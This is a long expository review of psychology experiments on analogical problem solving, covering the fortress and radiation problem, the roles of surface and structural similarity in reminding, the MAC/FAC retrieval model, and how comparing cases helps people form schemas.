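In the experiments so far, people knew that the story might help. For Experiment IV, Gick and Holyoak disguised the story as part of a memory test. Each of 27 students memorised three stories and wrote them down from memory. The fortress story came second, between one about wine merchants and one about identical twins. After a break of a few minutes, all the students received the radiation problem. Twelve also read that one of the earlier stories might give them a hint, but not which story or how it might help.

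Eleven of those 12 (92 percent) solved the problem, compared with three of the 15 (20 percent) who didn't get the sentence. Forgetting can't explain the difference. Gick and Holyoak divided the story into 43 small statements, and the two groups recalled about 32 and 34 of them. All 27 students remembered that the roads were laid out like spokes on a wheel.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many of the 15 thought of the story. Suppose that those who did were as good at using it as the people with the hint. Then:

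share who noticed × 0.92 = 0.20

This gives about 22 percent. But a few people solve the problem without any story, and in Experiment II they made up 8 percent. If n is the share who noticed, and the others solved the problem at this lower rate, then:

0.92n + 0.08(1 − n) = 0.20

The answer is now about 14 percent, or two of the 15.

Fifteen people are too few for a precise estimate. Three successes in 15 are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 4 to 48 percent, at 95 percent confidence. After correcting for people who would solve the problem without a story, the share who noticed the analogy could be anything from zero to nearly half, even if the other two rates in the formula are exactly right. The students' own accounts suggest the lower end. Two of the three who solved the problem gave incomplete answers and reported that they hadn't considered using the stories, so perhaps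 only one person noticed the analogy and used it. The effect of the hint is much more certain, because if the hint made no difference, a gap as large as 92 against 20 percent would occur less than once in a thousand times.

In Gick and Holyoak's Experiment V, 17 students memorised the fortress story without the other two. Of these students, 41 percent solved the radiation problem without a hint, and a hint raised the total to 76 percent. The formula now implies that about half of them noticed the story's relevance, close to the 47 percent who reported that they had thought of using it. Having fewer stories in mind may have helped, but the improvement on Experiment IV could also be due to chance.

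Another 20 students in Experiment V worked on the problem for ten minutes before they saw the story. Two solved it in that time. The other 18 then memorised the story, wrote it down and returned to the problem. Only seven of the 18 (35 percent of all 20 students) now found the solution, and six more found it after a hint. So most of the students who had been stuck knew a story with a parallel solution well enough to write it out, but did not apply it unprompted. The break itself did not help, since none of the ten students in a comparison group, who memorised the story about the twins instead, solved the problem after it.

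People who know that an earlier story is relevant have very little to search through. Gick and Holyoak point out that people given the hint could have tried each of the three stories, which nobody could do with everything they remember. General advice to look for analogies may therefore help much less. Trench, Rivas and colleagues, in *Spontaneous and Voluntary Analogical Retrieval During Problem-Solving and Hypothesis Generation*, found that such a prompt did not make people working on a problem more likely to think of a matching case.

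### Delay, context and later replications

Gick and Holyoak's participants got the problem minutes after the story, in the same session. Some who connected the two may have done so because they suspected that tasks from the same experimenter belonged together. In 1986 the psychologists Spencer and Weisberg tested how much transfer depends on this closeness in time and setting. Their participants read two stories that matched the radiation problem, which should have made transfer easier, since Gick and Holyoak had found in 1983 that two stories work better than one.

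In Spencer and Weisberg's first experiment, participants got the radiation problem six minutes after reading the stories, in a different context. The stories helped participants who were prompted to use them, but the rest did no better than people who hadn't read the stories.

The second experiment varied the delay and the context. After 45 seconds, transfer was clear if the problem came in the same context as the stories. If the context had changed, transfer was slight and too weak to distinguish from chance. After six minutes, transfer was weak in the same context and absent in a different one. Spencer and Weisberg concluded that a person can have the right schema and still not use it, because the setting helps bring it to mind. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, also found conditions in which unprompted transfer shrank sharply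 or disappeared.

Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus give the standard result: after reading a story that contains the solution, about 30 percent of people solve a similar problem without a hint and 75 percent solve it with one. They attribute the difference to people not thinking of the story, rather than not remembering it. Later replications have produced lower figures. Bauernschmidt's Purdue University dissertation, *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, repeated the comparison and found that people without a hint did no better than people who had never seen the story.

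Hashemi and Tubau's students read a Spanish translation of the story online, summarised it, spent about five minutes on an unrelated task, and then got the radiation problem. Seven of the 128 (about 5 percent) solved it before the hint. In Gick and Holyoak's Experiment II, 8 percent solved it without any story, so the story may not have helped anyone before the hint.

Even with the hint, only 36 percent of those who read the full story had solved the problem by the end, compared with 92 percent in Experiment IV. The reason isn't clear, but these students worked online with no experimenter present, and they had summarised the story instead of memorising it. We therefore can't always assume that nearly everyone can use the story once they think of it. Some of the people who fail without a hint have already thought of the story, or wouldn't be helped by thinking of it.

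### When people do notice

People may sometimes make such connections unaided, even though these experiments find a low rate of transfer. Christensen and Schunn, in *Spontaneous Access and Analogical Incubation Effects*, argue that the usual comparison makes unprompted transfer look smaller than it is. Researchers compare people who get a hint with people who don't, and those with the hint always do better. To find out whether people are ever reminded of the matching case unprompted, researchers need to know how they would have done without it.

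Christensen and Schunn therefore filmed 40 students as they worked for 45 minutes on a booklet of eight puzzles. Each student played the editor of a puzzle magazine. Every five minutes a "secretary" brought in another puzzle with its solution on the back, which the student had to read and rate for difficulty. Half of these extra puzzles had the same underlying solution as a puzzle the student had tried and left unsolved, and the other half were unrelated. For instance, a puzzle about a tennis tournament had a counterpart about Vikings who fight each other for a place in Valhalla.

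The film recorded which page each student turned to next. Christensen and Schunn used the students' behaviour after unrelated puzzles to work out how often they would have turned to the right page anyway. Early in the session, while students still had new puzzles to look at, this baseline was 1 percent, compared with 28 percent after a matching puzzle. Once they had seen the whole booklet, the baseline was 16 percent, compared with 66 percent after a matching puzzle. These figures exclude students who had already realised that the extra puzzles could help.

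After a matching puzzle, the students also solved 53 percent of the puzzles they had given up on, compared with 17 percent after an unrelated one. They spent less time on the puzzles they had received help with, so they hadn't simply tried harder.

Several things made noticing easier here than in the fortress experiments. Both the source and the target were puzzles, and students were already solving puzzles when they received the help. Christensen and Schunn acknowledge that their pairs also shared some surface features, as a tennis match and a fight do. The solved case also came after the unsolved one, so students had to recognise a solution to a problem already on their minds rather than recall an old story. The order may matter less than it seems, since putting the problem first made no difference in Gick and Holyoak's Experiment V. Students were more likely to go straight back to puzzles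 they had spent longer on, nearly four minutes on average compared with just over two.

The task people do when they first read a story also affects whether they use it later. In a second study, Hashemi and Tubau asked students to draw the fortress story instead of summarising it. Of those who drew the version with the layout, 16 percent solved the radiation problem without a hint, compared with 5 percent of those who had summarised it in the first study. In a third study, students who invented a situation with the same structure were also more likely to use the story without a hint.

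### Does the laboratory understate ordinary transfer?

Some psychologists think these experiments underestimate how readily people apply what they remember. People who memorise a story for a recall test attend to its wording and have no reason to wonder what else it might apply to. Gick and Holyoak themselves suggested that this could leave people with too detailed a version of the story. Adams, Kasserman and colleagues (1988) found in *Memory access* that people more readily recall useful information unprompted if they first met it while solving a problem rather than as a fact to learn.

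People also seem to use analogies freely in their work. Dunbar and Blanchette, in *The in vivo/in vitro approach to cognition*, found that scientists at laboratory meetings often drew analogies based on deep structure. But such a study can count only the analogies people make, not the useful cases they had once learned and failed to think of, which Gick and Holyoak did measure. Trench and Minervino (2014), in *The Role of Surface Similarity in Analogical Retrieval*, also raise the possibility that people sometimes make up an analogy on the spot instead of remembering one.

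Another version of the objection is about how familiar the pattern is. Raynal, Clément and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bridging the "retrieval gap"* that everyday life gives people ready-made categories, such as making up an excuse or giving up on a resolution. Few people have a category for forces that converge on a target. Students in their experiments read short anecdotes and reported any memories these brought to mind. When an anecdote combined a familiar pattern with an unusual subject, memories that shared only the pattern were more common than memories that shared only the subject. But the students knew their task was to report memories, and they had no problem to solve, so the experiments show that familiar patterns can bring distant cases to mind, but not how often people then use them.

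The percentages from the fortress experiments are therefore a poor estimate of how often people use what they know. Someone who has worked hard on a problem, or has a familiar name for its pattern, will probably do better. But in other respects the experiments made it easier to use a story than it is in ordinary life. Gick and Holyoak's participants had learned the story almost by heart a few minutes earlier, and it did solve the problem they were then given. A person who read a story once, months ago and for another purpose, has none of these advantages. Spencer and Weisberg's participants no longer benefited from two stories after six minutes and a change of context.

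## Why people are reminded of cases that look alike

Few people who know the fortress story think of it when they face the tumour problem. *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Keane used a story about a surgeon instead of a general. People thought of the surgeon story far more often, but they used either story equally well once they had it in mind. The subject of a story seems to affect whether people remember it at the right moment more than whether they can use it.

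### Matches of objects, actions and causes

To test this, researchers have to define how two stories are alike. *Structure-mapping theory*, which Gentner began to develop around 1980, distinguishes three kinds of match. Two stories match in their objects if they are about similar things, such as a hawk and an eagle. They match in their simple relations if similar things happen between the objects, as when one character attacks another in both stories. They match in their higher-order relations if events are connected in the same way, as when a gift causes an attacker to make peace in both.

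In "Milk is like water," both objects and relations match. In "Heat is like water," only the relations match, since heat flows but isn't wet. In "The glass tabletop gleamed like water," only the appearance matches. Objects are clearly surface features and causes are clearly deep structure, but simple relations fall in between, and researchers still disagree about how to count them.

Two stories can contain the same events but differ in their higher-order relations, such as whether a gift leads to a promise or a promise leads to a gift. According to the theory, people also prefer to match a set of events that cause one another over the same number of separate facts. When Clement and Gentner asked people which facts mattered most to an analogy, participants chose those connected to other matching facts.

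This theory describes how people compare two cases they already have in mind. Gentner and colleagues expected objects to matter much more when people retrieve a case from memory. Other researchers thought that people store cases under abstract headings such as goals and causes. If so, the case that makes the best analogy should also be the one most likely to come to mind.

### The hawk and the hunter

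In the second of their four experiments, Gentner and colleagues had 36 students read 32 short stories, 12 of them fillers. A week later the students read 20 new stories, each matching one of the originals, and wrote down any original that came to mind. Other students, who hadn't done the memory task, saw the pairs side by side. Some rated how similar the two stories were, and others rated how sound the match was, meaning how well a reader could use one story to predict the other.

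In one of the originals, a hunter shoots featherless arrows at an old hawk called Karla and misses. Karla offers him some of her feathers, and he gratefully promises never to shoot at hawks again. The table shows the four kinds of new story, each with its Karla version as an example and its average across all 20 sets.

| New story | What it shares with the original | Soundness (1 to 5) | Similarity (1 to 5) | Originals recalled |
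|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sportsman attacks an eagle, she gives him feathers, and he promises to stop | Objects, actions and causes | 4.41 | 4.50 | 56% |
| A country attacks its neighbour, which sells it computers, and it promises to stop | Actions and causes | 4.16 | 4.09 | 12% |
| An eagle gives a sportsman feathers for a promise, and he later shoots her with them | Objects and actions | 2.70 | 3.40 | 53% |
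| A country sells its neighbour computers for a promise, and the neighbour later uses them to attack | Actions only | 2.58 | 2.88 | 9% |

Matching objects raised recall by 44 percentage points, whether or not the causes also matched. Matching causes raised it by three points, which could be chance. But matching causes made a large difference to soundness, while matching objects made almost none. Across all 80 pairs of stories, soundness and recall were almost uncorrelated.

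People's general sense of similarity can't explain the memory results either. They rated stories with matching causes as more similar to the originals than stories with matching objects, but the stories with matching causes reminded them of the originals much less often.

The first experiment, with 30 students at MIT, gave the same order but higher figures. New stories with matching objects and actions brought the original to mind 78 percent of the time, those with matching actions and causes 44 percent, and those with matching actions alone 25 percent. Causes did help the MIT students' memory, though less than objects did. In the third experiment, stories that shared only objects with the original, with different events and causes, still brought it to mind more often than stories with matching actions and causes, 17 percent of the time compared with 7.

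These results could also have occurred if students had forgotten the causes after a week or had never taken them in. The fourth experiment tested this with 27 new students, who read the same 32 stories. A week later, half of them chose between two new stories for each original. Both had the right objects and actions, but only one had the right causes. The students chose correctly 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so they must have stored the causes. The others made the same choice between two stories without matching objects and were right 55 percent of the time, no better than chance. They had presumably remembered the originals just as well, but couldn't retrieve the right one without a hawk or hunter to remind them.

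### When a story line misleads

The students in these experiments had no problem to solve. When people do have one, being reminded of the wrong case can be worse than being reminded of nothing. In a 1984 study by Ross, summarised by Gentner and colleagues, people learned six principles of probability, each with its own story line, such as one about a drunk and his keys. They did better on a new problem if its story line resembled the one they had learned with the right principle, and worse if it resembled one they had learned with a different principle. In 1989 Ross measured remembering separately by checking whether people wrote down an earlier formula, even if they didn't go on to solve the problem. The story line had a large effect on which formula people remembered but little effect on whether they applied it correctly.

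Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, separated the same two steps with the radiation problem. Their source story was about an expensive lightbulb with a broken filament. A laser strong enough to repair the filament would shatter the glass, so the owners aim several weak lasers at the filament from different directions.

Holyoak and Koh wrote four versions of this story. Two versions changed a surface feature by replacing the laser with ultrasound, which is less like X-rays. Two changed the deep structure by giving a different reason for using several machines. In these, no single machine was strong enough and the glass was in no danger, so the beams no longer had to come from different directions to protect it. Students summarised one version, worked on some unrelated reasoning problems, and then tried the radiation problem, first without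 a hint and then with one.

| Version of the lightbulb story | Solved without a hint | Solved in all |
|---|---|---|
| Laser, fragile glass | 11 of 16 (69%) | 12 of 16 (75%) |
| Ultrasound, fragile glass | 6 of 16 (38%) | 13 of 16 (81%) |
| Laser, no machine strong enough | 5 of 15 (33%) | 9 of 15 (60%) |
| Ultrasound, no machine strong enough | 2 of 15 (13%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

Replacing the laser with ultrasound roughly halved the number who solved the problem unprompted, but made no real difference to the total after the hint. Changing the reason from fragile glass to the lack of a strong enough machine lowered both figures. Unlike Gentner and colleagues' second experiment, this one suggests that deep structure does help people think of a source. But part of the effect may come from what people stored when they read the source. Only 30 percent of those who read that no machine was strong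 enough mentioned the different directions in their summaries, compared with 66 percent of those who read about fragile glass.

People can also recall a case days later when a new problem closely resembles it on the surface. In another experiment, Holyoak and Koh recruited psychology students whose textbook explained the radiation problem and its solution. Three to seven days after discussing it in class, the students came to the laboratory and got the lightbulb problem without any hint. Seventeen of the 21 solved it, compared with one of ten students who used other textbooks. Spencer and Weisberg had found no transfer after six minutes and a change of context, but their participants had to apply a story about soldiers to a problem about rays. Holyoak and Koh's students were working with X-rays and lasers, which are more alike, and had studied the radiation problem for a course.

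Experts are reminded of misleading cases too. In 1988 Novick gave expert and novice mathematics students problems to study. Some resembled a later problem only on the surface, while others looked different but had the same solution. According to Gentner and colleagues, both groups often thought first of the superficially similar ones. The experts were more likely than the novices to retrieve the useful problem, and they rejected misleading ones sooner. At least some of an expert's advantage therefore comes from checking whether a remembered solution fits.

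### A quick search, then a careful comparison

Gentner and colleagues explain the difference between reminding and judgment with a computer model called MAC/FAC, short for "many are called but few are chosen". Mapping every case a person remembers onto a new problem would take too long, so the model searches in two stages.

In the first stage, called MAC, the program reduces every case to a list of how often each object, property, action and connecting term such as "cause" appears in its description. It then compares the new problem with every stored case by calculating a *dot product*, which means multiplying the problem's count for each feature by the case's count and adding up the results. It keeps the case with the highest score and any others within 10 percent of that score.

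In the second stage, FAC, the program maps the problem onto each of the surviving cases. It first finds every possible match between single elements, then combines these matches into larger sets in which each object has only one partner. It scores matches higher if they belong to a connected system. If the old case has something connected to this system that the new problem lacks, the program carries it over as a possible inference.

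An invented example shows how the two stages can disagree. Suppose a reader has stored the radiation problem in three statements:

- A doctor has a patient.
- Strong rays cause the destruction of a tumour.
- Strong rays cause the destruction of healthy tissue.

The reader also remembers a simplified fortress story:

- A strong army causes the destruction of a fortress.
- A strong army causes the destruction of villages.
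- Small groups on many roads cause the destruction of the fortress alone.

And the reader remembers a hospital story, whose lesson is about staffing:

- Overwork causes a doctor to give a patient a strong drug.
- The strong drug causes the destruction of a kidney.
- The destruction of the kidney causes the hospital to hire a second doctor.

In a third memory, a patient gave a doctor flowers that made the doctor sneeze. The table shows how many features these cases share with the radiation problem.

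| Feature | Radiation problem | Hospital story | Fortress story | Flower story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Patient | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Strong | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Destruction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Cause | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The hospital story scores (1 × 2) + (1 × 1) + (2 × 2) + (2 × 2) + (2 × 3) = 17. The fortress story scores 4 + 6 + 6 = 16, and the flower story 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. The cutoff is 90 percent of 17, or 15.3, so the hospital and fortress stories pass and the flower story does not. The hospital story scores highest because of its doctors and its patient. The counts show that both stories contain causes and destruction, but not what destroys what.

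For the second stage, we can use a simpler scoring rule than the real program's. Each matching element gets one point, plus one more if a matching cause connects it. A full causal statement is worth five points, one for the cause and two each for "strong" and "destruction". The fortress story matches both causal statements in the radiation problem, with the army as the rays, the fortress as the tumour and the villages as the healthy tissue, so it gets ten points. In the hospital story, only the statement about the drug and the kidney has the right form. The kidney can stand for the tumour or the healthy tissue but not both, so the story gets five points for one causal statement. The doctor and the patient add a point each, for a total of seven.

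The fortress story is now the better match. Its unmatched third statement suggests the answer, sending weak rays along many paths, whereas the hospital story would have suggested hiring another doctor.

The fortress story only just passed the cutoff, however. If the hospital story had mentioned doctors two more times, it would have scored 19 and raised the cutoff to 17.1, and the fortress story would have dropped out before the careful comparison began. The reader would have thought only of the hospital story, and perhaps seen that it was no use, even though they would have recognised the fortress story as the better match if shown both.

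Gentner and colleagues ran the model on nine of their story sets, with 36 stories in memory. On average, 3.3 stories passed the first stage and 1.5 passed both. Stories that matched the new one in every way passed both stages 78 percent of the time, those with matching objects and actions 44 percent, and those with matching actions and causes 11 percent. The students' recall followed the same order. The researchers translated the stories into logical notation themselves, and the counts depend on how they did so, as in the example above. The simulation shows that a simple search followed by a careful comparison can produce this pattern, but it doesn't show that human memory works this way.

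### Evidence that deep structure can come first

Raynal, Clément and Sander (2017) report in *Challenging the superficial similarities superiority account for analogical retrieval* that experts in politics and economics, like the scientists Dunbar and Blanchette observed, mostly used analogies with a shared structure, though some also shared surface features. Blanchette and Dunbar found something similar with ordinary participants, who imagined that a non-profit organisation had hired them to argue for or against a political strategy. Most of the participants' analogies came from outside politics and economics.

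People may invent such analogies rather than remember them, so Trench and Minervino used films that their participants had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Participants had to argue for a course of action in a situation that matched the plot of one of the films. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, 70 percent used the film when the situation also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30 percent when it didn't. Surface features again made a large difference, although 30 percent is well above the 12 percent average for stories that shared only actions and causes in Gentner and colleagues' second experiment.

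A more direct challenge comes from *Are Superficially Dissimilar Analogs better retrieved than Superficially Similar Disanalogs?* (Raynal, Clément and Sander, 2020). The target story is about Luigi, who sells pizzas from a truck. When a rival, Lorenzo, parks next to him, Luigi kindly helps him improve his dough, and Lorenzo is so grateful that he moves away. Participants had earlier read a story with the same structure, about two girls who like the same boy: one advises her rival on how to dress, and the rival gratefully gives him up. They had also read a story that matched only on the surface, about two pizza sellers who dress as Italians and later as Germans to sell sausages.

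Medical Xpress' *Our memory prefers essence over form* (2020) reports that 81.5 percent of 81 participants named the story with the same structure, while 18.5 percent named the one about pizza sellers. The share naming the story with the same structure stayed at around 80 percent when the researchers added more stories about pizza sellers, and when they kept participants busy for up to 45 minutes before showing them the target.

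Raynal and colleagues also argue that the earlier experiments were biased against deep structure. In the version where the sportsman shoots the eagle, she has still given him feathers in return for a promise, as Karla did. The stories differ only in the ending, so people who thought of Karla may have been responding to the deal as well as to the bird. This is a good objection to the 53 percent figure, but it doesn't explain two other results. Stories that shared only objects also produced more remindings than the true analogies, and the true analogies brought the original to mind only 12 percent of the time even though each new story matched just one original, so no misleading match was competing with it.

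Trench, Tavernini and colleagues (2020), in *Accessing Distant Analogs Over Superficial Matches*, replied that the story about the two pizza sellers was too weak a competitor because it shared objects with the target but no actions, whereas Gentner's surface matches shared both. They wrote four new sets of stories and tested 60 students. When the misleading story shared both objects and actions with the target, students recalled it more often than the true analogy. When it shared only objects, they recalled the two about equally often. Both results were less favourable to deep structure than the 80 percent in the pizza experiments.

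The two groups disagree partly about what counts as structure. In one of Trench and colleagues' targets, a stingy woman fixes her oven door herself to avoid paying a repairman. In the misleading story, a thrifty woman pays an electrician despite being short of money, and learns from watching him. Raynal, Clément and Sander (2024) point out in *The role of surface and structural similarities* that both women face a repair they can hardly afford, which they count as shared structure. But almost any two stories with the same actions have something in common if they are described generally enough. Without an agreed measure of structural overlap, each side can explain away the other's results.

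In their own experiment, Raynal and colleagues showed participants short filmed scenes. In one, a student gave his wobbly chair to a classmate and took the last good one. In another, a couple blew out candles on a cake to celebrate their anniversary. Participants then saw a guest at a birthday party find a hair on her piece of cake and pass it to another guest so that she could take the last clean piece. A second version used a different structure, in which someone gave up the last item for another person. Of the 113 people who named a single scene that it reminded them of, 72 percent named the one with the same structure, and 19 percent named the couple with the cake.

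In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the chair scene with one that no longer matched the target, and 88 percent of those who named a single scene chose the cake scene, the surface match. People evidently noticed the surface match but preferred the structural one when they had it. The instructions could have encouraged this preference, because anyone who remembered several scenes had to report only the best match. Participants had seen just six scenes a few minutes earlier, so some may have compared them before answering. The researchers tried to rule this out by showing nine scenes to another group, and the share choosing the structural match rose to 82 percent.

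### What could reconcile the results

Sander and Raynal propose that reminding depends on how people understand a situation when they first encounter it. Someone who has a familiar category for its structure, such as making up an excuse, stores the situation under that category and can use it to find others of the same kind. Someone who doesn't have one relies on the people, objects and setting. Sander and Raynal call this account ADAPTER. AlphaGalileo's *Content or form?* says they based it on a review of about a hundred studies from the past fifty years, and describes it as "the end of a debate".

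The newest experiments support part of this account. When Raynal and colleagues used anecdotes that paired a familiar pattern with its usual subject, as in giving up on a resolution to go to the gym, students reported 502 memories. Of these, 319 shared both the pattern and the subject, 59 shared only the pattern, and 15 shared only the subject. When the anecdote had an unusual subject, as in giving up on knitting, 211 of the 311 memories shared only the pattern and 16 shared only the subject.

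Students may have few memories of knitting, so the second result alone could exaggerate the importance of the pattern. But they surely have many memories of gyms and exams that don't involve abandoned resolutions or lucky pencil cases, and they hardly ever reported those memories. The first result also shows why surface features are a useful guide in ordinary life, since a case that looks like the present one often has the same structure too.

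ADAPTER is more compatible with MAC/FAC than the dispute might suggest. Raynal and colleagues propose adding a stage before the quick search, in which the person's categories shape how the new situation is described. Gentner and colleagues had already given much the same explanation of expertise. They said that experts describe all the problems in their field with the same abstract terms, so the quick search counts those terms too. In the invented example, suppose the reader thinks of both the radiation problem and the fortress story as cases of collateral damage, and that this term appears twice in each description. The search is as crude as before, but the shared term adds four points to the fortress story's score, bringing it to 20. The hospital story still scores 17, which is now below the cutoff of 18.

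But familiar categories can't explain all the differences. Raynal and colleagues also count the patterns in Gentner's stories, such as making a deal to avoid a bad situation, as familiar, yet Gentner's Illinois students seldom thought of the original story when they read a true analogy. Those students had read 32 stories a week earlier, while Raynal's participants in the story and film experiments waited 45 minutes at most. To find out how much the delay and the number of stories matter, researchers could mix the story about the two girls with 31 others, wait a week, then present the Luigi story. They would also have to vary whether the misleading story shared actions with the target or only objects.

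Both sides expect surface features to dominate when a pattern is unfamiliar. Jamrozik and Gentner tested this with positive feedback loops, in which a change causes more of the same change. An example about melting ice, which raises the temperature and so melts more ice, reminded people of an unrelated environmental science passage more often than of a microphone picking up the sound of its own loudspeaker.

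## What comparing several cases adds

Few people already have a category for forces that converge on a target. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, tried to help people form one. In the first part of the study, participants read a single story containing the solution. Some summarised it, some also read a statement of the underlying principle, and some saw a diagram of it. None of this helped them much with a matching problem.

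According to Pedone (2001), people had trouble thinking of the source or noticing that it was relevant, whether it was a diagram or a story. They may also have taken the lines in the diagram for the roads in the story rather than for a general picture of forces coming together.

In the second part, participants read two matching stories, such as the one about the general and another about a fire chief who has a circle of firefighters throw many buckets of water at a blaze at once. They summarised both and described how they were alike. Other participants did the same with one of these stories and an unrelated one. Those with two matching stories solved the radiation problem more often, both before and after a hint. While describing the similarities, many wrote something close to the general solution without being asked for a principle. The better this description was, the more likely they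 were to solve the problem. The stated principle and the diagram were very helpful with two matching stories, though they had helped little with one.

Holyoak and Koh point out that both groups had the same reason to suspect a connection between the stories and the problem, so suspicion can't explain the difference. They add that a person who has formed a schema may solve the problem from it without remembering either story.

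### How comparison brings out the principle

To compare the two stories, a reader has to match the general with the fire chief, the soldiers with the water, and the fortress with the fire. The soldiers and the water play the same part, though they have almost nothing else in common. Each is a large force that can't all go in from one direction, so someone divides it and makes the parts arrive together. A person who reads only the fortress story has no particular reason to describe it this way rather than as a story about a dictator and mines.

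*Reviving Inert Knowledge* (Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) gives an example from earlier work by Gentner and Clement. People who write about cigarettes alone mention that they are cylindrical, wrapped in paper and full of tobacco, while people who compare them with time bombs write that both do their damage after a period when none is evident.

A schema from such a comparison should also be easier to retrieve than either story. Suppose a reader remembers 20 details of the fortress story, and five of them also fit the tumour problem. A schema might keep those five and only one other. A quarter of the story matches the problem, compared with five-sixths of the schema. This higher proportion helps only if mismatches count against a case, and the raw totals in the earlier MAC/FAC example ignored mismatches.

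Comparison could also teach people to describe later problems in more general terms. A reader who has compared the stories might see the tumour as a target and the rays as a force from the start. Gentner and colleagues think this probably happens too, but it can't help people find memories they stored before the comparison.

### Reading two stories without comparing them

Catrambone and Holyoak tested whether the second story helps by itself or only if people compare it with the first. They divided 77 students into four groups, and every student got the radiation problem immediately after the stories.

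| What students read and did | Solved before the hint | Solved in all |
|---|---|---|
| Two matching stories, compared | 47% | 68% |
| Two matching stories, not compared | 16% | 74% |
| One matching and one unrelated story, compared | 16% | 53% |
| One matching and one unrelated story, not compared | 25% | 30% |

Before the hint, students who read two matching stories without comparing them did no better than students who had only one. After the hint they caught up with those who had compared the stories. They had evidently learned the solution well enough to use it, but hadn't noticed that it applied.

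Comparing the stories took extra work, so the effort alone might have helped. In their second experiment, Catrambone and Holyoak therefore had the students who didn't compare the stories summarise them a second time. The 97 students then spent half an hour on a questionnaire for an unrelated study. Some got the radiation problem straight afterwards, while others got it a week later in a different room.

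The advantage of comparison disappeared. Before the hint, between 6 and 11 percent of each group solved the problem, about the same as people who have read no story. Too few people solved it to show whether effort explained the earlier result. After the hint, 65 percent of those who had waited half an hour had solved the problem, compared with 42 percent of those who had waited a week. Because people without the hint did hardly worse after a week than after half an hour, Catrambone and Holyoak suspect that the change of context did more harm than the delay.

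### What made the lesson last

The next experiment changed one sentence of the radiation problem. The original mentioned a "sustained large dose" of rays, while the new version stated that the rays would destroy the tumour if they reached it "all at once" at a high enough intensity. The small forces in the stories also have to arrive together. No group's success rate rose clearly above the usual 10 percent, but students who had described the similarities well now solved the problem more often than those who had described them badly.

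Many students had compared the two stories badly because the instruction was so general. They wrote about themes such as a hero who saves the day. Catrambone and Holyoak therefore wrote more specific questions. One told students that a large army can't attack the fortress from one direction and that firefighters can't throw a large amount of water at the fire from one direction. Students had to write a similar sentence that replaced the army, the water and their targets with general words. The model answer was that a target is hard to overcome if nobody can aim a large force at it from a single direction.

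Students who got these questions also studied the model answers and then solved a third problem. In this problem, an aquarium designer wants visitors to see a model of the Titanic in a dark tank, but a bright spotlight would disturb the fish. The solution is to aim several dim spotlights at the ship from different places.

Before the hint, 53 percent of the students who had this training and the new wording solved the radiation problem, compared with only 18 percent of those who had the same training and the old wording. Among students who got less specific questions and no aquarium problem, 10 percent solved it with either wording. None of the 16 students who had read no stories solved it.

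The last experiment tested whether the training still worked after a week. Of 23 students who had compared the cases using the specific questions, 17 (74 percent) solved the reworded problem without a hint. Students who had solved the aquarium problem themselves did somewhat better than those who had read it as a story with its solution, but the groups were too small to show a reliable difference. With only 23 students, the true success rate could be anywhere from about half to nearly nine in ten, but even the low end is far above the 7 percent in the second experiment.

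Catrambone and Holyoak could not tell whether the specific questions or the third case mattered more. The wording of the problem clearly helped too, but someone who already knew the solution chose the words "all at once", and people can't count on that outside the laboratory.

### How well a schema predicts transfer

Catrambone and Holyoak also compared students by the quality of the schemas they wrote. They counted a schema as appropriate if it mentioned at least one of three parts of the solution: the forces are small, they converge on the target, and they arrive at the same time. In the last two experiments, the questions revealed the timing, so only the other two parts counted. The table shows how many students in each group solved the radiation problem before getting a hint.

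| Conditions | Appropriate schema | Poor schema |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 58% | 29% |
| Half an hour, original wording | 11% | 15% |
| A week, original wording | 14% | 0% |
| Half an hour, new wording | 38% | 8% |
| A week, new wording | 43% | 0% |
| Up to half an hour, more specific questions, both wordings | 32% | 12% |
| A week, most specific questions, three cases, new wording | 81% | 0% |

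Many of these groups are tiny, and the zero in the last row represents only two people. The second and third rows still support Spencer and Weisberg's conclusion that a person can have the right schema and not use it. An appropriate schema also helped students respond to the hint. In the second experiment, five of the seven students with an appropriate schema solved the problem after a week and a hint, compared with two of the eight with a poor one.

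These figures don't prove that the schemas caused the solutions. Students who describe two stories well may be better at this kind of problem, or may have tried harder. Comparing randomly assigned groups gives better evidence. In the fourth experiment, the most specific questions raised the share of appropriate schemas from 26 to 86 percent, and students who were asked those questions also solved the radiation problem more often.

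### Negotiators and their own memories

Gentner and colleagues studied comparison among people who had a practical reason to learn. They focused on the *contingent contract*, an agreement whose terms depend on a future event. For example, if a buyer doubts that a machine will last and the seller is sure it will, they can agree that the seller will pay if it breaks down within five years. People know particular forms of this, such as bets, but novice negotiators seldom recognise the general type and still miss chances to use it after a teacher has introduced it.

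In the first experiment, 124 management consultants, with about 15 years of work experience on average, read two short cases in which the parties made such a contract. Half were told to compare the cases, and half answered questions about each case separately. Although the cases were on consecutive pages, only 17 percent of those who studied them separately made any connection between them, versus 88 percent of those told to compare them.

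The consultants then negotiated in pairs over a different kind of deal, for which a contingent contract was the best solution. Of the pairs who had compared the cases, 59 percent agreed on such a contract, against 33 percent of the other pairs. Earlier studies, including one by Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson in 2003, had also found that comparing cases helped people with varying amounts of experience apply what they had learned to new negotiations.

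Before they negotiated, the consultants also tried to think of an example of the same principle, preferably from their own experience. Of those who had compared the cases, 55 percent gave a full example of a contingent contract, versus 35 percent of those who had studied the cases separately. The second group was twice as likely to offer a story that resembled the cases only loosely, such as one about getting a product shipped on time.

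The consultants had stored most of these memories long before the training, so comparing the cases can't have changed how they stored them. It must have given them a better description with which to search their memories. Nineteen consultants, 12 of whom had compared the cases, thought of "value billing", in which a client pays a low basic fee and a large bonus if the work succeeds. Consultants know this arrangement well but don't call it a contingent contract.

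Of the examples whose source the researchers could check, 68 percent matched the principle's structure, compared with 31 percent of those with no stated source. Some participants may have invented examples to fit the principle, but this result suggests that not many did, because the examples with no stated source should then have fitted best. Gentner and colleagues also found similar effects when they supplied the earlier cases themselves, which gave participants less opportunity to invent examples.

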